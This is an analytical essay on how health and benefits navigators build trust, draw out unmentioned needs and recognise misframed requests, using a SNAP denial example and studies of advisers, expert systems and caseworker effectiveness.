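A list of questions works only if the client is willing to answer them. Vargas's ethnography of health insurance navigators in Chicago is the closest look at how workers make clients willing. He trained as a navigator and, from September 2013 to January 2014, recorded 25 encounters between navigators and uninsured people on low incomes in four neighbourhoods. He was following a navigator in ten of them and an uninsured person who wanted to enrol in the other fifteen. Fifteen of the 25 encounters ended in enrolment.

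The training took three days, two in a lecture hall and one online, and covered insurance terms and the new law. Late on the second afternoon, instructors spent about five minutes on how to talk to disadvantaged clients, which the exam did not cover. They advised trainees to tell clients that they could get financial help, then enter the clients' information and let the computer calculate what they should get.

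One navigator, Amanda, arrived two hours early for a health fair at a church and found three volunteers in the basement complaining about county fees. She joined in with a complaint about speed cameras before she said who she was. One of the women, Tina, described her trouble with the enrolment website, and Amanda replied that confirming an email address was normal. Tina leaned back and crossed her arms. Amanda noticed, said plenty of people found the technology hard, and offered to help her on a laptop. Then Shavon asked whether Amanda got bonus points for signing people up. After Amanda said she didn't, Shavon mentioned for the first time that her job provided no insurance for her children.

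Abe met Joyce at a family evening in a youth club. He told her repeatedly that the decision was hers, and mentioned in passing that insurers could no longer refuse people because of existing medical conditions. Joyce interrupted to say that she had a hearing problem and had been "denied lots of things in the past". A week later he helped her apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She told Vargas afterwards that Abe hadn't lied to her or tried to sell her anything. His manner evidently helped, but a fact about the law prompted her to mention her hearing, and the training did cover facts of that sort.

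Other encounters went badly. Matt, a construction worker, asked Ray which level of insurance would suit someone earning $25,000. Ray said he could not legally recommend a plan and offered a video, a pamphlet and a web address, and Matt left. Tiffany, who had sold mobile phones, believed people changed their minds once they had heard the message three times. She told her client Alan, a graduate student who worked at a university that paid for his studies, that this made him unemployed and that he would get Medicaid. She did not ask what else the university gave him. She and Alan had attended the same high school and lived in the same neighbourhood, but neither learned this from the conversation.

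Vargas sorted what the navigators did into seven types and counted the encounters in which each occurred.

| What the navigator did | Client enrolled (15 encounters) | Client did not enrol (10 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the client in control | 13 | 0 |
| Kept a distance from officials or salespeople | 13 | 1 |
| Echoed the client's opinions | 7 | 0 |
| Acknowledged the client's frustrations | 4 | 0 |
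| Appealed to a shared ethnicity | 3 | 1 |
| Gave information | 0 | 6 |
| Insisted | 0 | 4 |

Vargas concludes that navigators who combined several ways of building trust enrolled people, while those who relied on just one did not. The numbers are almost too clean, and he developed the categories from the recordings when he already knew how each encounter had ended. The zero for giving information among the successes cannot be literal, because Abe explained Medicaid to Joyce, and another successful navigator, Janet, explained to her client why insurers were cancelling old plans. The category must mean encounters in which the navigator did little besides give information, and that label is easier to apply to a failure when you know the outcome.

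Other explanations fit the same 25 encounters. A client who has half decided to enrol is pleasanter to talk to and stays longer, which gives the navigator more chances to be warm. Vargas's sample figures also suggest that he saw most navigators with only one client, so he couldn't separate the effect of the technique from that of the navigator. A lack of trust doesn't explain Matt's case very well either. Matt told Ray he felt more comfortable with him than with a salesman because Ray earned no commission. Matt wanted an answer, but Ray gave him a link. Calvin, who was under the same ban in Wisconsin, still gave his clients more help than that.

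Enrolment is also only a rough measure of whether a worker has found out what someone needs, and successes in a church basement may have little effect on national figures. *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance coverage projections* estimates that publicly funded enrolment help has a very small effect on take-up, partly because few of those who enrol have seen a navigator. Still, the recordings show that Shavon and Joyce each disclosed something important after the navigator had dealt with a worry about being sold to or turned away.

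Three navigators at Maryland's two busiest urban trauma centres worked with young Black men recovering from violent injuries, who had more reason to be wary. These navigators too worked on trust and rapport before enrolment, and they involved the women who looked after the men. A mother or girlfriend may well know about a lost job or an old prescription that the patient won't mention, but she may also be the person he least wants to know about it. Privacy was one of the obstacles the navigators faced, along with proving identity and explaining insurance to people who had never had it.

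Some organisations hire people whom clients are already likely to trust. Community groups in the Chicago area recruited the 15 navigators in *First Year Open Enrollment Findings* because they shared the language, background and life experience of the Asian Americans they would serve. The navigators already had five to ten years of experience in community health, and their compulsory training was again mostly about eligibility, plans and subsidies. It may also help that navigators have less authority than doctors. A patient in *Exploring Patient Understandings of Navigation Services Within Alberta's Healthcare System* said that her heart raced when she asked a doctor questions, but that she could ask her navigator without fear of ridicule.

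An AI assistant that is honest about itself can do only some of this. It can leave the client in control and say that nobody earns a commission, if that is true. But it has no ethnicity to share with the client, and an assistant run by a state benefits agency can't honestly distance itself from the agency.

### How to put the question

Even people who are willing to talk mention fewer needs than one might expect when asked a general question. Patients bring about three concerns to a primary care visit on average, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but "What can I do for you today?" often brings out just one. The obvious remedy is to ask if there is anything else. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested whether the wording of that question matters in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*.

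The researchers recruited 20 family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with acute conditions. Patients listed their concerns on a survey before the visit and a camera recorded the visit, so the researchers could see which concerns nobody had addressed. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor to ask one of two questions after the patient had described the main problem. One was "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other replaced "anything" with "something".

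In the ordinary visits, 37 per cent of patients who had come with more than one concern left with a non-trivial one unaddressed. The researchers reported that asking about "something else" reduced this by 78 per cent (odds ratio 0.154), which would bring it to roughly 8 per cent. Asking about "anything else" had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.122). Among patients with more than one concern, 90 per cent said yes to "something" and 53 per cent to "anything". The likely reason is that English speakers use "any" mostly in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain"), so the word encourages people to answer no.

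A similar British study later found no such difference. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, recruited 21 GPs and 320 patients and compared "any other concerns", "some other concerns" and usual care. Patients discussed about the same number of concerns in all three groups. But only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers reported leaving without raising a concern they had planned to raise, so there was little room for improvement. "Are there some other concerns" is also rather odd English. Because this was a feasibility study and the team reported only descriptive statistics, it weakens the American result but doesn't overturn it. Leydon and colleagues think that asking early may matter more than the choice of word.

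A more important limit of the American experiment for benefits work is that neither question brought out concerns that patients had not already written down before the visit. "Something else" helped people say what they already intended to say. The cleaner did not come intending to talk about her medicines, because she doesn't know that they affect a food benefit, and she won't learn this from a general question, however well worded. In recordings of 144 American visits, patients also took questions of this kind to be about new problems and tended to leave out those that a doctor had already diagnosed. A client might likewise not mention a back that has hurt for ten years. Researchers have recorded benefits interviews too, notably at Jobcentre Plus offices in Britain, but recordings of ordinary practice can't isolate the effect of one word as a randomised trial can.

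When clients don't recognise a need, the worker has to name the subject. By asking "What do you spend on medicines each month?", the worker will uncover the cleaner's deduction even if she thinks the question is strange. Cancer clinics have taken this further with written lists. *Concerns raised by people treated for head and neck cancer* compares patients who filled in a 57-item list of possible concerns before seeing their consultant with patients who did not. Those with the list raised 2.5 more concerns on average. The study had only 67 patients, and consultants were assigned to the two groups only partly at random, but the gap is large. Legal Aid Chicago's *By partnering with legal experts a Chicago trauma center goes beyond the emergency room* describes a coordinator who goes through a legal needs assessment with violently injured patients at their bedside. Patients can join the programme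 regardless of citizenship status or criminal history, which removes one reason to keep quiet.

Asking about needs is easier to standardise than recording the answers faithfully. According to *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result of the 3D multimorbidity trial in general practice*, staff in a British trial of longer reviews for patients with several illnesses asked patients 99 per cent of the time which health problems mattered to them. But observers often saw nurses recast the answers in medical terms as they wrote them down, and some doctors regarded the patients' concerns as a distraction from the conditions they were supposed to be managing. A benefits worker can make the same mistake by typing only the new number of hours when a client says, "My back's been bad, so they cut my shifts."

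### In person, by phone and in writing

In 2013 the UK government moved much of its legal aid for debt, discrimination and education problems to a telephone service. Housing advice stayed available by phone and in person, so Burton (2018) could compare the two in *Justice on the line*. In 2014 she observed 22 interviews between advisers and clients, half of them by phone, and conducted 40 research interviews with advisers and clients, mostly at one national charity.

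Several telephone clients did not raise something important until the adviser was wrapping up the call. One had been discussing rent arrears throughout the call but only then mentioned the personal reasons behind them. Burton saw less of this in person, where advisers often began by letting clients tell the story in their own way. On the phone, advisers were more likely to ask a series of questions from the start. The late disclosures may come as much from how advisers ran the call as from the telephone itself, and advisers could invite clients to tell their story at the start of a phone call too. An AI assistant that begins with a series of form-like questions would presumably have the same trouble.

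Advisers who met clients in person could also look through their papers, find the right letter, spot where it contradicted the client's account and point to the line they meant. On the phone, clients read aloud paragraphs of standard wording while the adviser waited for the relevant sentence. Most had no easy way to send documents except by post. This is probably less of an obstacle now that clients can photograph a letter and send it to an assistant that reads images, but they still have to realise which letter matters. An adviser with the whole bundle may notice a letter that the client never thought to mention.

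The most worrying case was a Spanish-speaking woman whose telephone adviser struggled to take her instructions even with a support worker helping. Burton interviewed her in person a few days later, in English, and quickly got a much fuller account of a complex history of domestic violence. Burton had more time than an adviser with a caseload, so meeting in person may not explain all of the difference. Advisers can notice more when they meet a client, but they still have to follow it up, and Burton found that neither telephone nor face-to-face advisers probed very far in most interviews.

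The comparison has other weaknesses. Telephone clients were hard to recruit, and Burton interviewed only seven of them, compared with thirteen who had met their adviser. The two services also attracted different people. The main charity recorded a mental health problem for 28 per cent of face-to-face clients and 8 per cent of telephone clients, although it recorded disabilities differently in the two services. Her strongest evidence is that many telephone advisers agreed that it is harder to read a client's reactions and build trust quickly by phone.

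Text chat also removes the voice. A phone adviser can hear a client hesitate before saying "fine", but in chat the client can delete any sign of hesitation before sending the message. The review *Communication in Primary Healthcare* reports that patients in Danish recordings often used pauses in the consultation to bring up distress about their health or circumstances. When a chat pauses, nobody is sitting with the client, who may simply close the window. Still, being in the room with someone doesn't guarantee that they will take up a concern. In another set of Danish recordings in the same review, most doctors responded so minimally to patients' emotional concerns that they effectively shut them down and returned to the medical agenda.

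Writing before an appointment does help some people. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes an online form for patients to complete before seeing a GP. The paper reports that the form worked best for people who were at ease with technology and had hidden worries. After revisions, completion rose from 15 per cent of patients at the first practice to 50 per cent at the third. In *Improving Patient-Centered Care for Young People in General Practice*, young patients used a screening app to disclose needs in advance. One valued the GP's follow-up questions because they went beyond ticking boxes, but for a few patients, the doctor reached their answers only as time ran out. In both studies, patients were writing to a human professional they were about to meet, so the results don't show that people would tell an AI assistant as much.

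Burton's participants disagreed about whether embarrassing things are easier to say by phone. Telephone advisers thought they were, and one client who was feeling fragile liked having no personal contact. Advisers who met clients in person mostly thought the opposite. One client admitted lying on the phone to people who offered no sense of sympathy. Several clients, especially those from overseas, suspected that someone else might be listening, and preferred to talk in a closed room. Burton had not expected this, since the government had argued that anonymity would make the telephone more attractive to ethnic minority clients.

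A client using chat avoids the embarrassment of talking face to face and the risk that people in the waiting room will overhear. But chat also leaves a transcript, and she can't tell from the screen whether a caseworker, a fraud investigator or nobody will read it. An assistant can explain who can read the transcript before it asks about a partner who "stays sometimes", as long as its operator has decided who can and the explanation is true. It can do less for a woman whose partner checks her phone, and she may prefer to talk to someone in an interview room.

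## How do they recognise that a client is asking the wrong question?

Suppose the cleaner applied for SNAP on 3 March. After her interview on 10 March, the worker posted a request for proof of her wages. No proof arrived, so the office denied her application on 2 April. On 8 April she shows a navigator the denial letter and asks how to appeal. The office will reopen her application without a hearing if she hands in the proof in time. If the navigator only tells her that she has 90 days to ask for a hearing and gives her the number to call, the answer would be accurate but could cost her a month's benefit or more.

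Her request is misframed, meaning that it names the wrong remedy, programme or cause, so answering it as asked would not solve her problem. Spotting a misframed request takes a different skill from finding needs that clients don't mention. A worker can find unmentioned needs by asking about more things, but to spot a misframed request, the worker first has to doubt the specific thing the client asked for.

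### What an appeal would get her

Under federal rules, a SNAP appeal, officially a fair hearing, decides whether the office acted correctly. The state has up to 60 days to hold the hearing and decide. If the office told the client what was missing, offered to help her get it and gave her at least ten days, it acted correctly, and she will probably lose.

The cleaner would do better to finish the application she already has, which requires no new form. When a state denies an application because the household left a step undone, the denial letter must explain how to revive it. The household usually has 30 days from the date of the letter, which gives the cleaner until 2 May. If the missing step is proof, though, a state may count the 30 days from the date it first asked for the proof. In such a state, her last day is tomorrow, 9 April, so the navigator should look for the deadline before explaining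 anything.

If she meets the deadline, her benefit of about $250 a month starts on 1 April. She loses her March benefit of about $233, which is less than a full month's because the state counts only the days from her application onwards. If she files a new application on 8 April, she gets about $190 for the rest of April and may need a second interview. Reapplying costs her about $60 more than handing in the proof, but she will have to reapply once the deadline has passed.

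An appeal can still be worth making. If she did send the proof and the office lost it, the delay was the office's fault, and it owes her benefits back to 3 March. She can hand in a copy today and later ask for a hearing about March, as long as she asks within the 90 days.

The advice is different again for someone already receiving SNAP. If the office cuts off her benefits partway through a certification period and she asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, usually within ten days, the benefits continue until the decision. She will have to repay them if she loses, but she has money for food in the meantime. For her, "How do I appeal?" is a good question, and a navigator used to steering people away from appeals could do her real harm.

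### Four ways for the request to be wrong

The cleaner has chosen a remedy that won't work. If the facts were slightly different, the same request could be mistaken in other ways.

| What is wrong | The cleaner's situation | A question that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | She thinks the office decided that she earns too much, and she plans to argue about her wages | "What reason does the letter give?" |
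| The wrong programme | The letter is about Medicaid, which the same office handles, and her SNAP application is still open | "Which benefit is this about? Have you had any other letters?" |
| A remedy that won't work | The office followed the rules, so a hearing is unlikely to change the result | "Did you send them anything? What would you like to happen now?" |
| Too narrow a request | The office has her old address, so she never saw its request for proof and will miss its next letter too | "Did you get the letter asking for your pay slips?" |

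A navigator can usually tell from the agency's letter when a client is wrong about a decision or has confused one programme with another. Clients can also be wrong about the rules themselves. For example, a client might ask how to get her savings under an asset limit that her state does not apply to her.

A navigator needs more than the letter to recognise that an appeal is the wrong remedy. She has to know what a hearing can decide and what the client hopes to get from it. She also has to ask whether the client was receiving SNAP before the letter came, because the answer can reverse the advice.

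An overly narrow request is probably the easiest to miss, because answering it does some good. The cleaner hands in her pay slips and the office reopens her case, but a few months later it sends the next notice to her old address. Asking about the address could also change the advice about the appeal. If she told the office she was moving, the office made the mistake, and she may be able to recover the money for March through a hearing.

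### How librarians work back to the need

Librarians have long known that people ask for something other than what they need. Robert Taylor, an information scientist who interviewed librarians about their work, gave the standard account in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). He described four stages that a need goes through before a librarian hears it. It begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may not be able to put into words. The person then forms a rambling description of it in their mind, turns that into a proper question, and finally adapts the question to what they think the library can supply. Taylor called the result the compromised need.

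The cleaner's question may have a similar history. She first worries about running short of food, then thinks the benefits office has treated her badly, and then decides that somebody should make it look at her case again. By the time she reaches the navigator, she is asking how to appeal, perhaps because the letter has a paragraph headed "Your right to appeal" and she assumes that appealing is what people do.

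In a reference interview, the librarian tries to work back through these stages. Taylor sorted what librarians try to find out into five categories: the subject, the person's purpose, the person's background, how the request fits the way the library organises its material, and what sort of answer the person would accept. Purpose matters especially, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. The table's question about what the cleaner would like to happen now is a reference interview question.

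Benefits workers have to ask "why" more carefully than librarians do, because "Why do you want to appeal?" may sound like a challenge to someone who has just had a claim denied. For a chapter in the University of Bristol's *Advising in Austerity*, Alison Kite interviewed people who were getting help with benefit claims from Citizens Advice. Some described questions on claim forms and at medical assessments as tricks to disqualify them, but they mostly said their advisers' questions helped them explain themselves. The contrast may be weaker among clients in general, since these people had found an adviser and were mostly pleased with the help. Even so, a navigator would be wise to say why she is asking.

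### What researchers learned from callers and computer users

In the early 1980s, AI researchers were building expert systems, which applied a specialist's rules to a problem the user described. Most took the description as given. Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982), in *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, tested that assumption against transcripts of a radio programme on which callers asked an expert for financial advice. They found that the conversations were best understood as negotiations over what the problem was and what would count as an answer. They concluded that a program must let its users direct the conversation too. People who phone a radio station are unusual, and they know that others are listening, but they also have good reason to prepare a clear question. If even they needed to negotiate, a client with a letter she only half understands probably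 does too.

In *The Consultative Role of an Expert System* (1985), Alison Kidd drew a similar lesson from recorded conversations. She argued that people who consult an expert often have a remedy in mind and limits on what they can accept, and want to work out an answer that takes both into account. A program that only diagnoses the problem and gives a solution leaves out much of what they came for. If the cleaner can't miss another shift, for example, the navigator needs to know that before suggesting she take her pay slips to the office in person.

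Advisers who control the conversation can solve the wrong problem without anyone noticing. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods describes research by Alty and Coombs on advisers who helped computer users at universities. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution. The solution usually worked, but it often solved only the immediate form of the user's real problem. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and defined the problem together. But those sessions typically involved experienced users, who would have been easier to help anyway. The comparison doesn't show that sharing control would help beginners as much, and many benefits clients are beginners.

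Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986), in *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, reviewed attempts to build programs that could respond to a mistaken question. In one of their examples, somebody asks for the combination of the printer-room lock and is told that the door is open. The reply helps with the person's purpose without answering the question, as the navigator does when she tells the cleaner to hand in her pay slips.

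They also explain why a direct answer can reinforce a false belief. Someone who asks which French majors failed a course last term assumes that French majors took it. If none did, the answer "None" is true, but it suggests that some took the course and passed. Likewise, a navigator who tells the cleaner she has 90 days to appeal "the decision about your wages" reinforces her mistaken belief that the office made such a decision.

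Kaplan's CO-OP program looked for false assumptions whenever a database search found nothing or the answer was no. That works for the French majors but would not help the cleaner, because her question about appeals has an accurate answer and so the program would not look for a mistake. Language models easily handle wording that would have been too hard for CO-OP, and developers now test them on questions with false premises. But a question with an accurate and useless answer may well be harder for them than one with no possible answer.

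McCoy worked on confusions between similar things. If a user took preferred stock to be a kind of bond, the program would reply that it was not, explain what it was, acknowledge what the two had in common and then give the difference. A navigator can follow the same pattern with a client who has mixed up two benefits, explaining that a letter is about Medicaid and not SNAP, and that although both come from the same office, each has its own rules. McCoy's program had no way of recognising that the user was confused. Finin and colleagues expected this to be difficult because it depends on working out what the person is trying to do.

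Pollack, who had worked on the radio study, tackled that problem next. She dropped the usual assumption that a question reflects a workable plan. In her account, the expert considers how the asker's beliefs might differ from the expert's own, and looks for a plan that would make sense to someone who held them. The cleaner seems to believe that a hearing will make the office look at her case again, and that this will get her the benefit. The navigator shares the goal but knows that a hearing is a poor way to reach it. When Pollack studied computer users who asked an expert for help by email, she found that the expert sometimes explained how to do something they hadn't asked about because it was a better way to get what they wanted.

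In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) doubted that people usually have such plans. He thought they could often give a tidy account of their goals afterwards without having worked from one at the time. His project had built an experimental system to advise people about social security benefits, and he had come to think that adviser and client should work out an explanation together. If he is right, a worker who infers the plan behind a question may be inferring one the client never had. The cleaner may have no theory of what hearings do, so it is safer to ask her, which takes a few seconds.

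Correcting one mistake can also cause another. Suppose someone does need the combination to the printer room, and a colleague correctly says that it is 8-9-8. If the combination changes every week, the colleague should say that too. Finin and colleagues suggest as a general rule that if an answer may lead the listener to a false conclusion, the speaker should say enough to prevent it. A navigator who tells the cleaner, "You don't need to appeal, just hand this in," may leave her thinking that she has no right to appeal or that the money for March is gone. The navigator can avoid both misunderstandings by saying, "Hand this in today, and you can still ask for a hearing about March."

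### From a story to a legal issue

Some clients arrive with a story about being treated badly but no particular question, so the adviser has to find the legal issue in the story. In another chapter of the University of Bristol book, Emily Rose, a law lecturer, describes how employment advisers and solicitors working with Citizens Advice do this.

Advisers begin by letting clients talk, which puts clients at ease and gives the adviser an outline of who did what and when. Then they ask about things that matter legally but may not seem important to the client, such as whether the employer followed the correct procedure or paid for unused holiday. Advisers called this "ferreting out" information, and it can uncover claims the client did not know about. They also collect a standard set of facts, such as how long the person worked there and whether they were legally an employee, because these determine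 which laws apply.

For the cleaner, the standard facts would be whether she is a new applicant, when the office asked for proof, and when it denied her. She might start her story with the rude person on the phone and leave out all three facts.

The legal issue may take time to appear. One specialist told the researchers that he spent the first few weeks of a dispute in "fact finding mode". Advisers may write to the employer or help the client raise a formal grievance before anyone knows whether there is a claim. If there is one, they still have to judge whether it is worth pursuing. One solicitor had let sympathy for a client influence her advice. She said it was kinder to tell someone that their case was weak than to let it hang over them for a year or two.

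These are advisers' own descriptions of how they work. The people Burton observed rarely probed far in interviews, so recordings might show that advisers settle on a legal category sooner than they think. But some clients describe the same skill. One woman who spoke to Kite had tried for four years to claim a disability benefit by herself. She had left some of her difficulties off the form because she did not think they were "disabled things". Her adviser had "gone into widescreen", she said, and the claim succeeded. Other clients said advisers asked how they would manage in particular situations, which reminded them of problems they had not written down.

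Citizens Advice has tried separating diagnosis from advice. A client's first contact there is typically a diagnostic interview in which the worker gives no information. An advice appointment follows, perhaps after a wait. This keeps workers from rushing to answer the wrong question. But Sue Evans, the director of Bristol Citizens Advice, writes in the University of Bristol book that getting past the problem a client first presents takes longer than the ten minutes allowed. She thinks the system serves the organisation more than the client. If the cleaner's deadline is tomorrow, a wait for advice would fail her. Evans's staff now try to notice when a phone call or a short letter would settle the matter, and do it on the spot.

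Evans was responding to the case of Lucy, who was 25, pregnant and homeless. Lucy had moved to Bristol for a job, but her previous employer had refused to release the holiday pay she was counting on for a deposit. She approached 11 sources of help. At Citizens Advice, someone saw her for about five minutes, told her that no service was likely to help because she had no local connection, and gave her a booklet for homeless people. Holiday pay is Rose's example of a claim that clients overlook, and in Lucy's account nobody asks about it. But an adviser who spent the appointment on that claim would not have found her a bed that night. Lucy had asked the right question, and Evans thinks she mainly needed time, local information and somewhere to charge her phone.

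### When the new question is not the client's

Workers who are good at spotting the wrong question can come to distrust every question. When a client wants something the worker considers a poor use of her time, the worker may politely overrule her by talking about "what she really needs". One woman whose benefit had stopped told Kite that she had said to her doctor, "it's not about the money, it's they don't believe me". If she asks how to appeal, a navigator might get her payments restarted by sending in a form, but perhaps she cares more about being believed, and a hearing might give her that chance.

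Advisers can also force a grievance into whatever category they have available. Rose's advisers acknowledged that they and their clients could both feel that an employer had been unjust even when the client had little basis for a claim. It is then tempting to pursue only the part that the law recognises, such as unpaid holiday, and drop the rest. A program's design can restrict the problem in a similar way. In *Planning for Problem Formulation in Advice-Giving Dialogue*, Decitre, Grossi and colleagues describe a program they built that helped private investors formulate their problem before it looked for a solution. It translated everyday goals into financial ones, so that buying a car in five years became a need for cash on a certain date. But it always treated the problem as an investment plan made up of an emergency fund, cash needs and a long-term investment. Someone who should have paid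 off a debt first would presumably still have been given an investment plan.

The usual reply is that a good adviser checks the new version of the problem with the client before acting on it. People do this in ordinary conversation by paraphrasing what they have understood, and Finin and colleagues argue that advice is unsafe without it. They also point out that when an expert and a user disagree about the facts, the user may be right. The navigator might say, "It sounds as if you want the benefit to start as soon as possible, and you're less worried about March. Is that right?" The cleaner can then reply that she took her pay slips to the office herself on 20 March and has a stamped receipt, so the appeal that looked like a mistake now looks like a good idea.

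This reply answers most of the objection, provided the check is real. Someone who depends on an adviser may agree to anything that sounds competent. People may be even less likely to question a computer. Gilbert reports that in 1980s studies of human-computer conversations, people asked for few explanations, even when a person was secretly playing the computer. People may now be readier to argue with an AI assistant, but a bare "Is that right?" still gives a hesitant client little to disagree with. It helps to tell her what she would be giving up, because she can object to "You'd probably lose the money for March."

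Samuel Kirwan, who interviewed advisers and went through the Citizens Advice training himself, found that advisers had to help anxious or angry clients see their options clearly, although some advisers say they avoid the problem by only ever giving people their options. His chapter of the University of Bristol book describes how advisers handle clients who are set on enforcing a right. One adviser would tell such a client that she was absolutely right, explain what the other side could lawfully do in return, and send her away to think it over and decide how far to take it.

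It also matters who suggests the alternative. A navigator has nothing to gain from suggesting that a client hand in the proof first, but an eligibility worker who gives the same advice, which may be just as good, also spares her office a hearing. Federal SNAP rules forbid states to interfere with anyone's freedom to request a hearing, and a clear spoken statement that the client wants to appeal counts as a request. So if the cleaner says, "I want to appeal," the worker must treat that as a hearing request, however sensible it would be to hand in the proof first. An AI assistant run by a state agency should likewise pass her request on before it mentions the pay slips.

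## How reliable is the human skill?

Advisers say they find claims that clients had missed and talk clients out of hopeless appeals, and many clients agree. But neither can know what would have happened without the adviser. A cleaner who sent in her pay slips after seeing an adviser might have done so anyway. Measuring the effect of a worker's help requires comparing similar people who did and did not get it. Economists have done this in large randomised trials and in offices that assign clients to workers more or less by chance. They found good evidence that personal help matters, but much weaker evidence that it matters because of workers' special insight.

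### Does personal help do more than information?

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports a trial with about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania. All of them were on Medicaid, so they probably qualified for SNAP, but they were not receiving it. One group was sent nothing. A second got a letter from the state saying that they might qualify and giving a state agency number to call. A third got almost the same letter, but with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit. Its staff filled in the application by phone, told callers which documents to send, offered to check them, and helped with any later questions from the state. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with callers who applied.

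Within nine months, 6 per cent of people who were sent no letter had enrolled, compared with 11 per cent of those sent only information and 18 per cent of those also offered help. About 30 per cent of people in each letter group called, so the offer of help didn't make them more likely to call. But 45 per cent of those who called the nonprofit enrolled, compared with 23 per cent of those who called the state.

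The letter plus help cost about $60 for each additional person enrolled, compared with $20 for the letter alone. That works out to about $85 for each enrolment that the help added beyond the letter's effect, which is still small compared with the roughly $1,300 a year that new enrollees received in benefits.

The trial gives less reason to think the staff had unusual insight. The state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, so the help seems to have worked mainly by getting people to apply. The similar rejection rates may understate what the staff did, because they also encouraged people who were only mildly interested. Applicants in the helped group failed more often because they withdrew or missed an appointment, and less often because they were ineligible, than applicants in the group that heard nothing.

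The staff also asked detailed questions about expenses, to get each caller the largest benefit the rules allowed. Yet people who enrolled because of the letter and the help got about as much in benefits as those who enrolled because of the letter alone. This weakly suggests that the questions uncovered little extra money. The two groups may have had different incomes, and those who applied through the state also had an interview in which a worker could ask about expenses.

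Benefits Data Trust assigned calls to its staff in rotation, which let Finkelstein and Notowidigdo compare employees' results. They found no statistically significant differences. If the help had depended on a rare talent, a few employees should have stood out, so it seems more likely that ordinary competent staff can get someone through a form.

Two French experiments separate telling people about benefits from helping them apply. For *Take-up of Social Benefits* (2025), Castell, Gurgand and colleagues worked with the agency that runs France's family, housing and income benefits. In late 2017 the agency invited half of about 60,000 job seekers with little or no unemployment benefit to an hour's meeting with a social worker about 15 benefits. About 21 per cent of those invited had a meeting, most of them because the agency had phoned to arrange it. Having a meeting made people 29 per cent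 more likely to start receiving a new benefit within six months.

A year earlier, the researchers had emailed 20,000 similar job seekers a link to an online calculator that showed what they could claim. About 18 per cent completed a calculation straight away, so the calculator reached nearly as large a share of people as the meetings did. It had no significant effect on how many received benefits.

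The results for different benefits suggest that the meetings worked because social workers helped people apply, rather than because people trust a social worker more than a website. Social workers could start an application on the spot for benefits that their own agency ran. They could only explain how to apply for health benefits, which a different agency ran, and the meetings made no difference to how many people got those. The meetings also made more difference for benefits with complicated forms. Information alone evidently achieved little, even when a trained person gave it. An AI assistant that only tells a client what she qualifies for might do no better than the calculator.

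The social workers also had software with a decision tree that suggested which benefits to discuss, and they could overrule it. They didn't always use it, but they found it especially useful for benefits that their own agency did not provide. This fits the trouble that Moorhead and Robinson's specialists had outside their own field.

In both countries, the help mostly missed the people who needed it most. In Pennsylvania, people who enrolled without a letter received $146 a month on average, compared with $101 in the group that could get help, so the letter and the help had brought in people with higher incomes. They were also healthier. The 70 per cent who never called looked needier than those who did. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting would have raised the take-up of income benefits by 19 percentage points among people who stayed away, compared with 7 points among those who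 came. The first figure comes from a statistical model, because those people never had a meeting. But the social workers also thought that the people most in need had not turned up, and were disappointed. Navigators who go out to meet people, as Amanda did in Chicago, may do more for the people most in need than an excellent interviewer who waits for a call, but neither trial tested that.

### How much does it matter which worker a client gets?

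The Pennsylvania helpers did about equally well, but eligibility workers apparently do not. Cook and East's *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work* (2023) used records of SNAP applicants who were assigned to caseworkers effectively at random. It found that the caseworker affected whether an applicant received benefits at all, probably because some caseworkers are more helpful than others with a complicated application. Equitable Growth's *New evidence suggests that receiving benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* notes that some applicants therefore got benefits while similar ones did not. Eligibility workers can affect the result in more ways than a nonprofit's phone staff can, since they conduct the interview and decide when the proof is good enough.

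The best measurements of such differences come from European employment offices. Many offices in Sweden and Austria assign job seekers to caseworkers by date of birth. One caseworker might take everybody born from the 1st to the 5th of any month, which stops the best caseworkers from getting the easiest clients. Researchers can then compare how quickly each caseworker's clients find work. They usually report the effect of having a caseworker one standard deviation above average, roughly one who is better than five in six colleagues.

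Ziegler (2025), in *How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?*, found that clients of better caseworkers in Austria worked six more days in their first year and earned about 2 per cent more. The differences between caseworkers were largest for older people and foreign nationals. Hervelin and Villedieu (2023), in *The Role of Caseworkers in the Labor Market Integration of Young Unemployed*, found a bigger effect for young people at special French agencies, where clients of better caseworkers worked 14 per cent more days over two years. Swedish caseworkers do differ in effectiveness, but less than schoolteachers do, according to Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström (2021), in *What makes a good caseworker?*.

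Averages like these can hide workers who make no difference. Schiprowski (2020), in *The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance*, studied Swiss job seekers who lost a meeting because their caseworker was unexpectedly absent. They stayed unemployed 5 per cent longer on average. But losing a meeting had no effect when the caseworker was in the less productive half, and more than twice the average effect when the caseworker was in the more productive half.

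Good caseworkers are surprisingly hard to identify in advance. Cederlöf and colleagues had unusually rich data, but neither education nor scores on the military ability tests that many of the male caseworkers had taken predicted how well a caseworker did. Having been unemployed made no difference either. Clients of female caseworkers found work slightly faster. Caseworkers with at least two years' experience did better than recent recruits, but further experience didn't help. Caseworkers who had previously worked in the client's industry shortened unemployment by about 3 per cent, perhaps because they understood the jobs better or knew people who were hiring.

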